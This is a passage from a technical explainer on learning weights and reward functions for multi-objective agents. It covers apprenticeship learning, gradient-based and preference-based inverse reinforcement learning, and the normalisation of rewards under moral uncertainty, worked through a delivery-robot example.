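$$\big|\mathbf w\cdot J(\pi) - \mathbf w\cdot J(\pi_E)\big| \le \|\mathbf w\|\,\|J(\pi) - J(\pi_E)\| \le \varepsilon$$

for every weight vector of length at most one, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng also bound the number of demonstrations needed. With ten features, about 12,000 trajectories are enough for the learner to fall short by at most 10 per cent of the highest conceivable return, with 95 per cent confidence. This is a worst-case figure. They say plainly that the algorithm may not recover the true reward function, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches matching as the practical substitute for recovering it.

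### Imperfect demonstrators

A learner that matches a demonstrator also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator's returns are (0.6, 0.5), which B beats on both objectives. No weights on the simplex make the demonstrator's policy optimal, so the inequalities have no solution. Abbeel and Ng's learner would also get returns of about (0.6, 0.5).

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the problem into a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly a random mixture, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator:

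$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mathbf w \in \text{simplex}}\ \sum_i w_i\,\big(J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_E)\big).$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first, and a learner who moved second could choose the optimal policy for the opponent's weights and so do at least as well as the demonstrator. In the example, the learner should follow B on nine days out of ten and A on the other. Its returns are then (0.73, 0.63), 0.13 more than the demonstrator's on each objective, so it gains 0.13 whatever the true weights are. The opponent's best choice is *w* = 0.7, which is the least favourable weight for the learner, not an estimate of what the demonstrator values.

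The gain depends on knowing that more of each feature is better. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) notes that the set of permitted weights is a choice. Syed and Schapire use the simplex, and Abbeel and Ng use all vectors up to a certain length. Syed and Schapire show that their method can also handle features of unknown sign if a copy of each feature, multiplied by −1, is added. But the opponent can then penalise departures from the demonstrator in either direction, so the learner can guarantee only that it matches the demonstrator.

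An imperfect demonstrator can still provide good evidence about the weights if we know the most it could fall short of the optimum. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) relax the inequalities by each demonstrator's maximum shortfall. They work with the reward for each situation and action, but the same idea applies to weights. Suppose a demonstrator with returns (0.6, 0.5) falls short by at most 0.15. The comparison with B then requires 0.7 − (0.5 + 0.1*w*) ≤ 0.15, so *w* is at least 0.5. If a second demonstrator has returns (0.5, 0.6) and the same maximum shortfall, *w* is at most 0.5. Together, the two demonstrators show that *w* is exactly 0.5, whereas a perfect demonstration of B left a range of 0.4.

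This precision depends on the exact shortfall, however. A maximum shortfall of 0.16 would leave a range from 0.4 to 0.6, and a maximum of 0.14 would rule out every weight. Kim and colleagues prove that extra demonstrators never enlarge the set of possible rewards, and that the set can shrink to the right one even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Both the proof of recovery and the example assume that the stated shortfalls are correct, and it isn't obvious how anyone would know them without knowing the reward.

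### Gradients that cancel

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and Syed and Schapire's both have to find a new optimal policy for each guess at the weights. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, avoid this by considering only small changes to the demonstrator's own policy. Suppose the policy depends smoothly on some parameters θ. The gradient $\nabla_\theta J_i$ lists how fast the return on objective *i* changes as each parameter changes. If the policy is optimal, no small change can raise the weighted return, so the weighted gradients must cancel:

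$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta J_i(\theta_E) = 0, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

For example, suppose the delivery robot can help any share *x* of the people it meets, which leaves it able to make 1 − *x*² of the maximum deliveries. As *x* rises, help increases at a rate of 1 and deliveries change at a rate of −2*x*. The weighted rates cancel when −2*xw* + (1 − *w*) = 0, which gives *w* = 1/(1 + 2*x*). A robot that helps half the people has a weight of 1/2 on deliveries, and one that helps a quarter has a weight of 2/3. The demonstration gives an exact weight instead of a range because this trade-off is smooth.

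The weights can be recovered exactly only if the policy has enough parameters. If saving battery is added to the robot's objectives, *x* still supplies only one equation, but there are now two unknown weights. Duplicated objectives also prevent the weights from being determined uniquely. Pirotta and Restelli remove redundant objectives, in effect giving them zero weight, but this is a convention and doesn't show that the demonstrator ignores them. The gradients must cancel at an optimal policy, but they also cancel at the worst one, so cancellation doesn't prove that a policy is optimal.

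In practice the learner has to estimate the gradients from demonstrations. Pirotta and Restelli prove that the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most

$$\sqrt{2\Big(1-\sqrt{1-(\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\Big)},$$

where ε is the largest error in any gradient and ρ measures how widely the estimated gradients spread out. If ε is a tenth of ρ, the weights are off by at most 0.10. If it is half of ρ, the limit is 0.52, and when the two are equal the limit is 1.41, which is the greatest possible distance between two points on the simplex. So accurate gradients aren't enough if they nearly line up. And if no weights make the gradients cancel, the method returns the weights that leave the smallest remainder, which Pirotta and Restelli consider reliable only when the remainder is small.

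*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) applies similar mathematics to an agent that is still learning. Each training step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the weighted gradient. Suppose the robot moves from *x* = 0.2 to *x* = 0.23 with a learning rate of 0.1. The weighted gradient is then 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3, so −0.4*w* + (1 − *w*) = 0.3 and *w* = 0.5. An observer who can see these steps and knows the learning rate can therefore infer the weights before the robot becomes optimal.

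### Comparisons when the rewards are known

If a person makes no mistakes, their weights must give the trajectory they prefer a higher weighted return than the alternative. Each preference therefore cuts the simplex in two and rules out one side. If the delivery robot's owner prefers A's results to C's, *w* is above 0.5. If the owner also prefers B's to A's, *w* is below 0.7. These two preferences leave a range of 0.2, half as wide as the range left by a demonstration of B. With three objectives, the simplex is a triangle and each cut is a straight line across it.

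If the learner could halve the remaining range with every question, ten answers would narrow the weight to about one part in a thousand. But a cut at a given weight requires a pair of trajectories with the right trade-off, and the robot's three policies provide cuts only at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Comparing two trajectories gives no information about the weights if one is better on every objective. Methods such as MORAL therefore choose their questions carefully, as a later section describes.

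When people make mistakes, an answer makes some weights less likely but rules out none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring A to C is the logistic function of β(2*w* − 1), where β is the person's reliability. If all values of *w* are equally likely beforehand, a single answer in favour of A raises the probability that *w* exceeds 0.5 from 50 to 93 per cent when β = 10, but only to 62 per cent when β = 1.

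Noise does help in one way, because the frequency of each answer shows how strong the preference is. If somebody with β = 1 chooses A over C 60 per cent of the time, then 2*w* − 1 must be about 0.41, so *w* is about 0.70. A person who never made mistakes would choose A every time, so repeating the question would add no information. But the calculation requires knowing β. With β = 2, the same 60 per cent would mean that *w* is about 0.60.

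A different pair of trajectories can separate the two explanations. The person should choose A over B 50 per cent of the time if β = 1 and 45 per cent of the time if β = 2. In principle, enough varied comparisons determine every product β*w*ᵢ. Because the weights sum to one, the products sum to β, and dividing each product by β gives its weight. In practice, telling 45 from 50 per cent takes several hundred answers.

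### How many comparisons are enough

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, offer a general bound. For *d* objectives, they state that the number of comparisons needed to bring the estimated weights within about ε of the true ones, with probability 1 − δ, is of order

$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Halving the error would take four times as many comparisons. This assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that differences between return vectors are bounded, and that these differences span all *d* dimensions, so that every direction in the space of weights is tested.

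Cherukuri and Lala describe their result as recovering hidden reward functions, but the bound they prove concerns unknown weights on known reward functions. The proof uses a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences between the trajectories' return vectors, which a learner cannot compute without knowing the reward functions. They also aim to recover the Pareto front, but if the return vectors are known, the front doesn't depend on anybody's preferences, and the learner could compute it without asking any questions.

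It is also unclear whose weights their model describes. In the error-free version, a person prefers one policy to another if some permitted weights favour it. If the permitted weights are the whole simplex, the person prefers A to C (take *w* = 0.8) and also C to A (take *w* = 0.2). The rule makes sense only if all the answers come from one weight vector. But to recover a set of weight vectors, the proof uses a separate regression for each of many directions in that set, with subsets of the data designed to cover them. That requires some way of telling which answers came from which weights. The number of regressions can also grow as (1/ε)^(*d*−1), which is on the order of 10,000 for five objectives and ε = 0.1.

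The algebra in the proof doesn't give the stated rate either. The proof first bounds the error in the regression's loss by ε′, using about *d*/ε′² comparisons, then shows that the error in the weights is proportional to the square root of ε′. Estimating the weights to within ε therefore requires ε′ to be about ε², which takes about *d*/ε⁴ comparisons. At ε = 0.1, this is a hundred times the stated figure. The stated rate is the usual one for logistic regression on well-spread data, so a sharper proof would probably give it. But the differences can span all *d* dimensions and still nearly line up, in which case the constant hidden in the bound can be enormous.

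Cherukuri and Lala also argue that no method can do better than *d*/ε². They compare two possible weight vectors, (1, 0, …, 0) and (cos ε, sin ε, 0, …, 0), and mistakenly treat the second entry as zero in both. Correcting this strengthens their argument, because only one of the *d* − 1 pairs of trajectories in their example then distinguishes the two vectors at all well. A learner who receives pairs at random has to wait for that pair, so the claimed limit follows when ε is small. It doesn't follow for a learner who can choose the questions, because that learner would ask about the informative pair every time.

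### When the rewards are unknown too

If the reward functions are also unknown, behaviour can't separate the weights from the scales of the rewards, because it depends only on their products. For example, doubling the reward for help and halving its weight changes nothing. The same holds if the weights must sum to one. Weights $w_i$ can be replaced by any other positive weights $v_i$ that sum to one, as long as each reward $r_i$ is replaced by $(w_i/v_i)\,r_i$. The combined reward stays the same in every situation, and so does behaviour, with or without mistakes. Weights of (0.5, 0.5), for instance, become (0.9, 0.1) if the first reward is multiplied by 5/9 and the second by 5. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any positive weights, even when they are restricted to the simplex. A weight can be interpreted only once the scale of its reward is fixed.

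One person's choices aren't enough to separate the rewards from each other. If the weights are equal, a penalty for breaking vases could belong to either the delivery reward or the help reward without changing their sum. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, 2017) constructs candidate reward functions from the condition that gradients cancel, instead of asking a designer to supply them. These rewards could explain the whole policy, so they needn't correspond to objectives that anybody would recognise.

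Kim and colleagues normalise the rewards by requiring them to be non-negative and to sum to one over all situations and actions. This doesn't rule out a constant reward, which fits all the demonstrators because it makes every policy equally good.

Data from several people can help if they share the same basis reward functions and differ only in their weights. Let each row of a matrix *W* hold one person's weights, and let **r** be the list of basis rewards. The people's combined rewards are *W***r**, and for any invertible matrix *M*,

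$$W\mathbf r = (W M^{-1})(M\mathbf r).$$

The basis rewards *M***r** with weights *WM*⁻¹ explain everybody's behaviour equally well.

Suppose the true basis rewards are *d* for deliveries and *h* for help, and replace them with the blends 0.8*d* + 0.2*h* and 0.2*d* + 0.8*h*. Somebody with true weights (0.6, 0.4) now has weights (0.67, 0.33), which are still on the simplex. Somebody with true weights (0.9, 0.1) would need about (1.17, −0.17), which are not. Requiring non-negative weights thus rules out a basis that is too narrow for the most extreme person. (Some methods allow negative personal weights, which a later section discusses, and so lose this protection.)

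A basis can also be too wide, and restricting weights to the simplex doesn't prevent this. With 1.2*d* − 0.2*h* and 1.2*h* − 0.2*d* as the basis rewards, everybody's weights are still positive and sum to one. The learner could choose the narrowest basis that fits everyone, which is the true basis if one person cares only about deliveries and another only about help. But the learner cannot tell from the data whether the group includes such people.

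For *k* basis rewards, *M* has *k*² entries, and requiring each person's weights to sum to one generally imposes *k* equations on those entries. With five basis rewards, 20 of the 25 degrees of freedom remain, although requiring non-negative weights limits their range. Even this count assumes that the learner can measure the size of each person's combined reward, for instance from how often a person of known reliability gives each answer. If people never make mistakes, the learner sees only their rankings. It can then rescale each person's weights separately, so doubling a basis reward is again undetectable.

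MORAL avoids mixing the objectives by learning each marginal reward function from a different expert's demonstrations. The scales remain undetermined.

### Allowing people to answer "incomparable"

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much one person's comparisons can reveal about separate objectives if the person has more ways to answer. The person may prefer the first trajectory or the second, call them equally good, or call them incomparable, meaning that each is better on some objective. The idea developed from Bianconi's master's thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, which proposed three models of such answers.

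Reward-learning methods usually discard pairs of options that people cannot decide between. Drago and colleagues argue that these pairs show where the objectives conflict. They also cite experiments in which people who could put off a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one.

They set four conditions for any model of the answers. If the first trajectory is far better on every objective, the most likely answer should be to prefer it, and likewise for the second. If the two are equal on every objective, the most likely answer should be "equal". If each is far better than the other on some objective, the most likely answer should be "incomparable".

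Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model can meet these requirements and also have a convex loss. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the person's answer, and convexity in the differences between returns would help to ensure that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. The proof considers a line along which the first trajectory gains on one objective and loses equally on another:

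1. At both ends of the line, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability approaches a limit above one-quarter. Its loss therefore approaches a finite limit at both ends. A convex function on a line can do that only if it is constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability *p* everywhere on the line.
2. In the middle, where the trajectories are equal, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable". So *p* is below one-half.
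3. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it approached a positive limit at one end, convexity would prevent it from falling on the way there. Its value in the middle would then be no higher than that limit, which is below *p*, and this contradicts step 2.
4. At each end, the two preferences therefore share the remaining 1 − *p*. Neither can reach *p*, so each has a limit above 1 − 2*p*, which is positive. By the argument in step 1, their probabilities are constant too.
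5. The probability of "equal" is whatever remains, so it is also constant. It is zero at the ends and hence zero in the middle, where it should be the highest of the four.

Their own model extends Bradley–Terry. Let $\delta_i$ be the first trajectory's return on objective *i* minus the second's. Let *D* be the sum of these differences, and let *S* be their spread, the square root of the sum of their squared deviations from their mean. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

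| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Prefer the first | *D*/2 |
| Prefer the second | −*D*/2 |
| Equal | *a* |
| Incomparable | *b* + *gS* |

The constants *a* and *b* describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and *g* describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *g* = 0.5, the person prefers the first trajectory 84 per cent of the time when the differences are (3, 3), and answers "incomparable" 64 per cent of the time when they are (3, −3). The model has no separate weights. An objective that matters more to the person has a larger reward, and this convention removes the ambiguity between scale and weight.

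The answers depend on the differences only through *D* and *gS*, so what they reveal follows from the table. With two objectives, *S* is proportional to the size of the gap between $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. If *g* is known, a learner with enough varied comparisons can find the sum and the size of the gap, and therefore both rewards, but not which reward belongs to which objective. When all trajectories have the same length, the learner also cannot detect a constant added to a reward at every step, because the constant cancels in the differences.

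With three objectives, very different rewards can give the same *D* and *S*. Suppose one trajectory is better than another by 3 on the first objective and equal on the others, so the differences are (3, 0, 0). A rotation of the three rewards turns these differences into (2, −1, 2), which have the same sum and spread. Under the rotated rewards, a pure improvement looks like a trade-off, and no number of comparisons would reveal the error. Drago and colleagues prove that infinitely many such rotations and reflections exist.

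An unknown *g* adds an ambiguity even with two objectives, because doubling *g* and halving the spread leaves the answers unchanged. Differences of (3, −1) would then look like (2, 0). Drago and colleagues recommend guessing a value of *g* at least as high as the true one, which brings the learned rewards closer together. If the guess is twice the true value, a weight of 0.8 on a learned reward corresponds to a true weight of 0.65, and weights from 0 to 1 cover only true weights from 0.25 to 0.75. The resulting policies are all still optimal for some true weights, but a designer would miss the policies for more extreme weights.

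With three objectives, rotation also moves the weights around the centre of the triangle. Equal weights do not move, so the policy that is best for the plain sum is Pareto-optimal. Weights within about 0.41 of the centre cannot leave the triangle, so they also lead to Pareto-optimal policies. Weights nearer the corners might correspond to true weights with a negative entry. In the worst case, at a corner, some other policy could be better on every objective by up to a quarter of the largest range of returns on any objective. For four or more objectives, Drago and colleagues offer no useful guarantee away from the centre.

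An experiment on a five-by-five grid illustrates the theory. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and moves for 20 steps. One objective rewards being in the bottom-right cell, another rewards being close to the top row, and an optional third penalises cells next to two obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated person who followed the model exactly gave one answer for each of 5,000 pairs of trajectories.

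With two objectives, the learner recovered the reward for the bottom-right cell almost perfectly, and the reward for the top row up to a constant. With three, it produced the kind of mixing that the theorem predicts. Part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, and the top-row reward wrongly gave a higher value to the bottom-right cell.

The test was easy because the learner was given the true value of *g* and the correct form of the model, and the experimenters used the true rewards to match each learned reward to its counterpart. Real people may call two trajectories incomparable because they are tired or the question is unclear, and the model would treat many of those answers as evidence of conflict between objectives.

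More informative questions would remove much of the ambiguity. Some researchers ask people to compare trajectories on one objective at a time, so that each answer concerns a single reward. Others state the weights and ask which trajectory is better under them. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that stated weights supply the information their comparisons lack, but object that people would first have to quantify how well each trajectory does.

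## Why each reward is normalised before it is weighted

With raw returns, a designer can get policy B from the delivery robot only by setting the weight on deliveries between about 0.004 and 0.023. Dividing each objective's returns by the largest available return widens that interval to between 0.3 and 0.7. Both intervals describe the same trade-off, but a designer who tries weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 will find B only with the normalised returns.

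### Division by the optimal value

A bad scale does more harm when a learner has to infer the weights from people's answers, and this is why MORAL normalises its rewards. For each expert, inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward function $r_i$ and a policy $\pi_i$ that imitates the expert. Peschl and colleagues then replace the reward with

$$\tilde r_i(s,a) = \frac{r_i(s,a)}{|J_i(\pi_i)|},$$

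where $J_i(\pi_i)$ is the imitation policy's expected return under its own reward function. The imitation policy should be close to optimal for that reward, so this is roughly division by the optimal value. It needs no extra training, because the policy already exists. If the imitation policy reaches only 80 per cent of the best possible return, the divisor is too small and the objective counts for 25 per cent more than it should.

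MORAL keeps a probability distribution over the weights and uses the Bradley–Terry model to update it after each answer. Peschl and colleagues worry that large rewards make the model so steep that one answer can remove much of the distribution. With equal weights, A scores 14.65 more than B on the raw returns, so the model gives a probability of about 0.9999996 that the robot's owner prefers A. After normalisation, B scores 0.2 more than A, and the probability that the owner prefers A falls to 0.45.

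Suppose that all values of *w*, the weight on deliveries, are equally likely at first, and the owner says that B is better. The probability that *w* is below 0.1 then rises from 10 to 92 per cent on the raw returns, but only to 12 per cent after normalisation. The larger rise is a problem if the owner ever answers carelessly, because on the raw scale the model gives an owner with *w* = 0.5 only a one-in-2.3-million chance of choosing B by mistake. Later answers correct the error slowly. Each answer in favour of A raises the odds of *w* = 0.5 against *w* = 0.01 by a factor of only about 2.5, so it would take 16 of them to make the two equally likely again.

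A gentle model learns slowly. In an appendix, Peschl and colleagues include an extra constant *c* in the normalisation. Because *c* multiplies every reward equally, a larger *c* makes each answer count for more without moving the breakpoints. The owner's answer raises the probability that *w* is below 0.7 from 70 to 75 per cent when *c* = 1, and to 91 per cent when *c* = 10.

### When zero has no meaning

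Dividing by the optimal value makes sense only if a return of zero is a meaningful baseline. Suppose each episode lasts 50 steps and the delivery reward includes 2 extra points per step, whatever the robot does. Every delivery return rises by 100, so A, B and C now have 200, 170 and 100. No preference changes, because the extra points cancel in any comparison between policies. But after division by 200 the return vectors are (1, 0), (0.85, 0.7) and (0.5, 1), and the breakpoints move from 0.3 and 0.7 to about 0.46 and 0.82. A robot with *w* = 0.4 therefore switches from B to C and stops making deliveries. If the extra points add more than about 133 to each return, even equal weights lead to policy C.

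When all episodes have the same length, a constant added to a learned reward at every step cancels out of the maximum-entropy model, just as it does in comparisons. The constant therefore can't be determined from the data, and the learner may return any value for it. This makes normalisation difficult because the divisor depends on that constant.

Constants can also push the optimal value towards zero. If every delivery return is 99.9 lower than in the original table, the best return is 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 makes the raw differences between policies ten times larger, so A is the best policy for any *w* above about 0.002.

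No odd constant is needed for this to happen. A reward of −1 for each broken vase has an optimal value of exactly zero, since the best a robot can do is break none. An imitation policy that breaks one vase in every hundred episodes gives a divisor of 0.01, so each vase counts as 100. And if the learner estimates that divisor from 100 episodes, there is a 37 per cent chance that it sees no breakages and has to divide by zero. (Peschl and colleagues at least avoid one trap by using the absolute value, because dividing by a negative return would reverse the expert's preferences.)

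An argument from economics supports the same divisor. *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal, 2000) gives axioms under which the best social policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with each person's weight equal to one over the most utility that person could get from society's resources. In the delivery robot example, A and C each serve one objective and ignore the other, like the dictatorships in the title, and after division by the optimal values both score 0.5 at equal weights. However, receiving nothing is a natural zero when people divide up goods, and a learned reward function has no such baseline.

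In MORAL, rescaling also changes the distributions that Theorem 3.1 refers to. Dividing $r_i$ by $c_i$ makes the probabilities proportional to exp($r_i/c_i$) instead of exp($r_i$), so the trained policy becomes a compromise between altered versions of the experts.

In the earlier one-step example, two experts chose the first action with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and equal weights led to a compromise of 0.6. Their rewards were the logarithms of their action probabilities, so their policies had returns of about −0.325 and −0.500. If we divide each reward by the absolute value of its expert's return, the theorem applies instead to experts who would choose the first action with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.06. The compromise rises to 0.88 because normalisation gives the first expert more influence simply for being more predictable.

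### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what to do if you are unsure which moral theory is right. A popular proposal is to score each option under each theory and add up the scores, weighting each by your credence in the theory (the probability you give it). The theories correspond to the objectives in this sum, but their scores have no natural unit.

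*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) brought the problem into reinforcement learning with versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from *X* people onto one bystander. Under the utilitarian theory, each option loses one point per person harmed. Under the deontological theory, only harm that the agent causes is penalised, so diverting the trolley scores −1. With equal credence in each theory, diverting has the higher total when *X* is above 2. When Ecoffet and Lehman change the −1 to −10, the deontological ranking of the options stays the same, but diverting has the higher total only when *X* is above 11.

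Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge scales by what they call the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. They show that a natural-looking scale can easily violate this principle. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by people's average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. If the two are scaled to agree about worlds with one person, which seems reasonable, then almost any real choice that affects population size in a world of billions has enormous stakes on the total view and tiny ones on the average view, so the total view determines the choice even if you think it very unlikely.

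They also consider the objection that fairness is owed to people and not to theories. If a decision matters little under a theory, perhaps that theory's scores for it should be small. The objection seems at least as strong for a robot's objectives, since a designer may well want vases to count for less than people. Giving objectives equal influence is a reasonable default when nobody knows how their scales compare, but it is hardly a reason to overrule a designer who does know.

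### Four scales based on differences

Adding the same constant to every return does not change a divisor that measures differences between returns. Several such divisors exist, and their supporters mostly disagree about which differences should matter.

**Range normalisation** divides each reward by its best return minus its worst. Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral theories, applied to one decision at a time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object that it ignores everything between the extremes. In their example, Sophie has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarianism whose scores run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The theory that forbids lying puts almost every option at the top or the bottom of its scale, so lying loses the full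 range on that theory, while saving a family gains only a minute fraction of the utilitarian range. Under this rule, Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the ban on lying were only 0.000001 per cent.

Dividing each reward by its maximum minus its mean is the normalisation Armstrong (2018) found most appealing in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. The mean is what a random policy earns, the maximum is what the best policy earns, and moving from one to the other is, in a sense, an agent's whole job. But the rule treats mirror-image objectives differently. Suppose nine policies out of ten break no vases and score 1, while the tenth scores 0. The mean is 0.9, so the divisor is 0.1. For the mirror image, where nine policies score 0 and one scores 1, the divisor is 0.9. The first objective ends up with nine times the influence for no obvious reason, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues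 reject the rule because of cases like this.

**Standard deviation.** Philosophers call this variance normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour it. One of their arguments is geometric. An objective that gives every policy the same return has no say at all, so its say could be its distance from the nearest such objective. Write the returns of *n* policies as a point in *n*-dimensional space. The nearest point with all its entries equal has every entry at the mean, and the distance to it is

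$$\sqrt{\sum_\pi \big(J_i(\pi)-\bar J_i\big)^2} = \sqrt{n}\times \text{standard deviation}.$$

Giving the rewards equal influence then requires equal standard deviations, assuming straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest gap in any one entry, the same argument requires equal ranges, and if it is the sum of the gaps, it requires equal average distances from the median. Admittedly, straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

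Their other argument comes from voting. Equal say could mean that adding a tiny amount of credence to one theory, when nothing is known about how the rest is divided, improves the decision by the same expected amount whichever theory it is, as measured by that theory. They prove that only variance normalisation achieves this. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, and not the size of the improvement, each theory should instead be normalised by the average difference between two random options. Variance is the only scale that some version of each argument supports, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence for it.

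Variance normalisation also helps in cases like Sophie's. Suppose one theory gives half the options a score of 0 and half a score of 1. Its range is twice its standard deviation. If a second theory gives 98 per cent of the options a score of 0.5, 1 per cent a score of 0 and 1 per cent a score of 1, its range is about 14 times its standard deviation. Normalisation gives both theories the same standard deviation, so the second theory's scores then cover about seven times as wide a range as the first's.

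**Random dictator.** In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong replaced the random policy with one that picks an objective at random and does whatever is best for it. The divisor is

$$J_i^* - \sum_j p_j\, J_i(\pi_j^*),$$

where $J_i^*$ is the optimal value for objective *i*, $\pi_j^*$ is the best policy for objective *j*, and $p_j$ is the chance of picking that objective. For the delivery robot with equal chances, the random dictator follows A half the time and C half the time, which gives normalised returns of (0.5, 0.5). This is only a baseline for measuring. An agent that really let a random objective dictate would never follow B, but one that uses the baseline to set its scales can.

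### Irrelevant and duplicated options

In the original robot task, dividing by any of these scales gives the same result as dividing by the optimal value. Each objective takes the values 0, 0.7 and 1 across the three policies, so the objectives have the same range, mean and standard deviation, and B is best for *w* between 0.3 and 0.7. Small changes to the task make the scales give different results.

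We could add a policy E, in which the robot parks across doorways. It delivers nothing and gets in people's way, so its returns are (0, −4) and nobody would choose it. Or we could leave E out and list policy C eight times, once for each street where the robot could start its rounds, although the starting street affects neither objective. The table shows the values of *w* for which B is best.

| Divisor | 100 added to delivery returns | Policy E added | Eight versions of C |
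|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value | 0.46–0.82 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.30–0.70 |
| Range | 0.30–0.70 | 0.08–0.32 | 0.30–0.70 |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.30–0.70 | 0.14–0.46 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Standard deviation | 0.30–0.70 | 0.09–0.34 | 0.33–0.73 |
| Random dictator | 0.30–0.70 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.30–0.70 |

When E is available, three of the divisors make a robot with equal weights switch from B to A. Adding an option that would do great harm to people makes the robot stop helping them, because that option increases the divisor for the helping reward and so makes help count for less.

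Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in their experiments with variance normalisation. They gave the agent a "doomsday" action that scores −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The agent never used it, but diverted the trolley much less often. A simplified calculation shows why. If the dilemma is a single choice, with equal credences and *X* spread evenly between 1 and 10, the agent without the doomsday action diverts the trolley when *X* is above about 6. With the doomsday action, *X* would have to be above about 32, so the agent never diverts the trolley.

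One could delete any option that is worse than another on every objective before computing the scales, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this is fragile. If doomsday scores well under a third theory, it has to be put back, even if that theory has almost no credence. They suggest computing the variance only over actions the agent actually takes, but they did not test this.

The random dictator ignores E because no objective would choose it, but other irrelevant options can still affect the result. Suppose the robot also has a policy F, in which it drives through crowds at full speed, makes 300 deliveries and injures so many people that its help counts as −100. F is now the best policy for deliveries, so it enters the baseline. The divisor for deliveries rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and the divisor for help from 0.5 to 50.5. At equal weights the robot does not choose F, but it switches from B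 to A. Division by the optimal value errs in the other direction. F triples the best delivery return, so the robot switches to C. Armstrong notes that no normalisation can ignore all irrelevant options if it leads to Pareto-optimal policies and doesn't let one objective decide everything.

A better reply to the problem of duplicates is to give each policy a probability instead of counting policies equally, so that the eight versions of C together count as much as the original. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the probabilities that a decision-maker would have assigned to the options before learning anything about the world. Somebody still has to decide which policies are versions of the same thing, which is hard in a task with millions of policies.

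Variance has a subtler problem of this kind, which Armstrong considers a big worry. Suppose parcels arrive on half of all days and people need help on the other half. The robot can see which kind of day it is, so a policy is a plan for both kinds. Now suppose it can also see whether it is raining on a helping day. It rains on half of those days, but the rain affects nothing. A random policy makes separate choices for rainy and dry days, and these partly average out. The variance of the help reward halves and its standard deviation falls by 29 per cent, so dividing by the standard deviation gives help 41 per cent more influence. The range and the maximum minus the mean don't change. Armstrong concludes that the range, which he calls simplistic, has the best formal properties of the scales he compared in 2018. He had worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, so this is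 a disagreement about which failures matter more.

The random dictator has two defects of its own, one of which is that it can count weights twice. If the chance of picking an objective equals its weight, an objective with a high weight has a baseline close to its optimum. Its divisor is then small, which increases its influence a second time. For the robot, B would be best only for *w* between about 0.40 and 0.60.

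The other defect appears when the baseline equals the optimum, which makes the divisor zero. Suppose the robot has a third objective, saving battery, on which A and C score 1 and B scores 0.9. Whichever objective is maximised alone, the robot can follow A or C and get a perfect battery score. The battery objective therefore gets infinite weight, which rules out B even though it scores only 0.1 lower. Armstrong replies that in such cases the objective usually has many optimal policies, and the other objectives can be used to choose among them. Here that leaves only A and C, so the compromise, B, is still ruled out.

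### Exaggeration

People who know how the scaling works may report false preferences. Suppose that *w* = 0.51 and an advocate for deliveries has true normalised returns of 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C. If the advocate reports these honestly, B is chosen. Under range normalisation, the advocate can instead claim that B is worth 0. This doesn't change the scale, because the highest and lowest returns stay the same, but A now has the highest combined score and the advocate gets 1 instead of 0.7.

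This lie fails under variance normalisation because the extreme report has a larger standard deviation. Deliveries therefore lose influence, and the robot follows C, the worst policy for the advocate. But a milder lie still works. If the advocate says B is worth 0.2, the robot follows A. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt proved a kind of resistance to lying for variance, assuming the liar doesn't know the other objectives, but the advocate here does know them. One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that, under the random dictator, an advocate could reduce the others' influence by nominating a policy slightly worse for itself but disastrous for everyone else, which would increase the others' divisors.

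How much this matters depends on where the rewards come from. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that when a designer has written a theory as a reward function, the theory's preferences can be computed from that function. A reward function learned from demonstrations does not act strategically either, but the person who gave the demonstrations might.

### Every normalisation is a choice of weights

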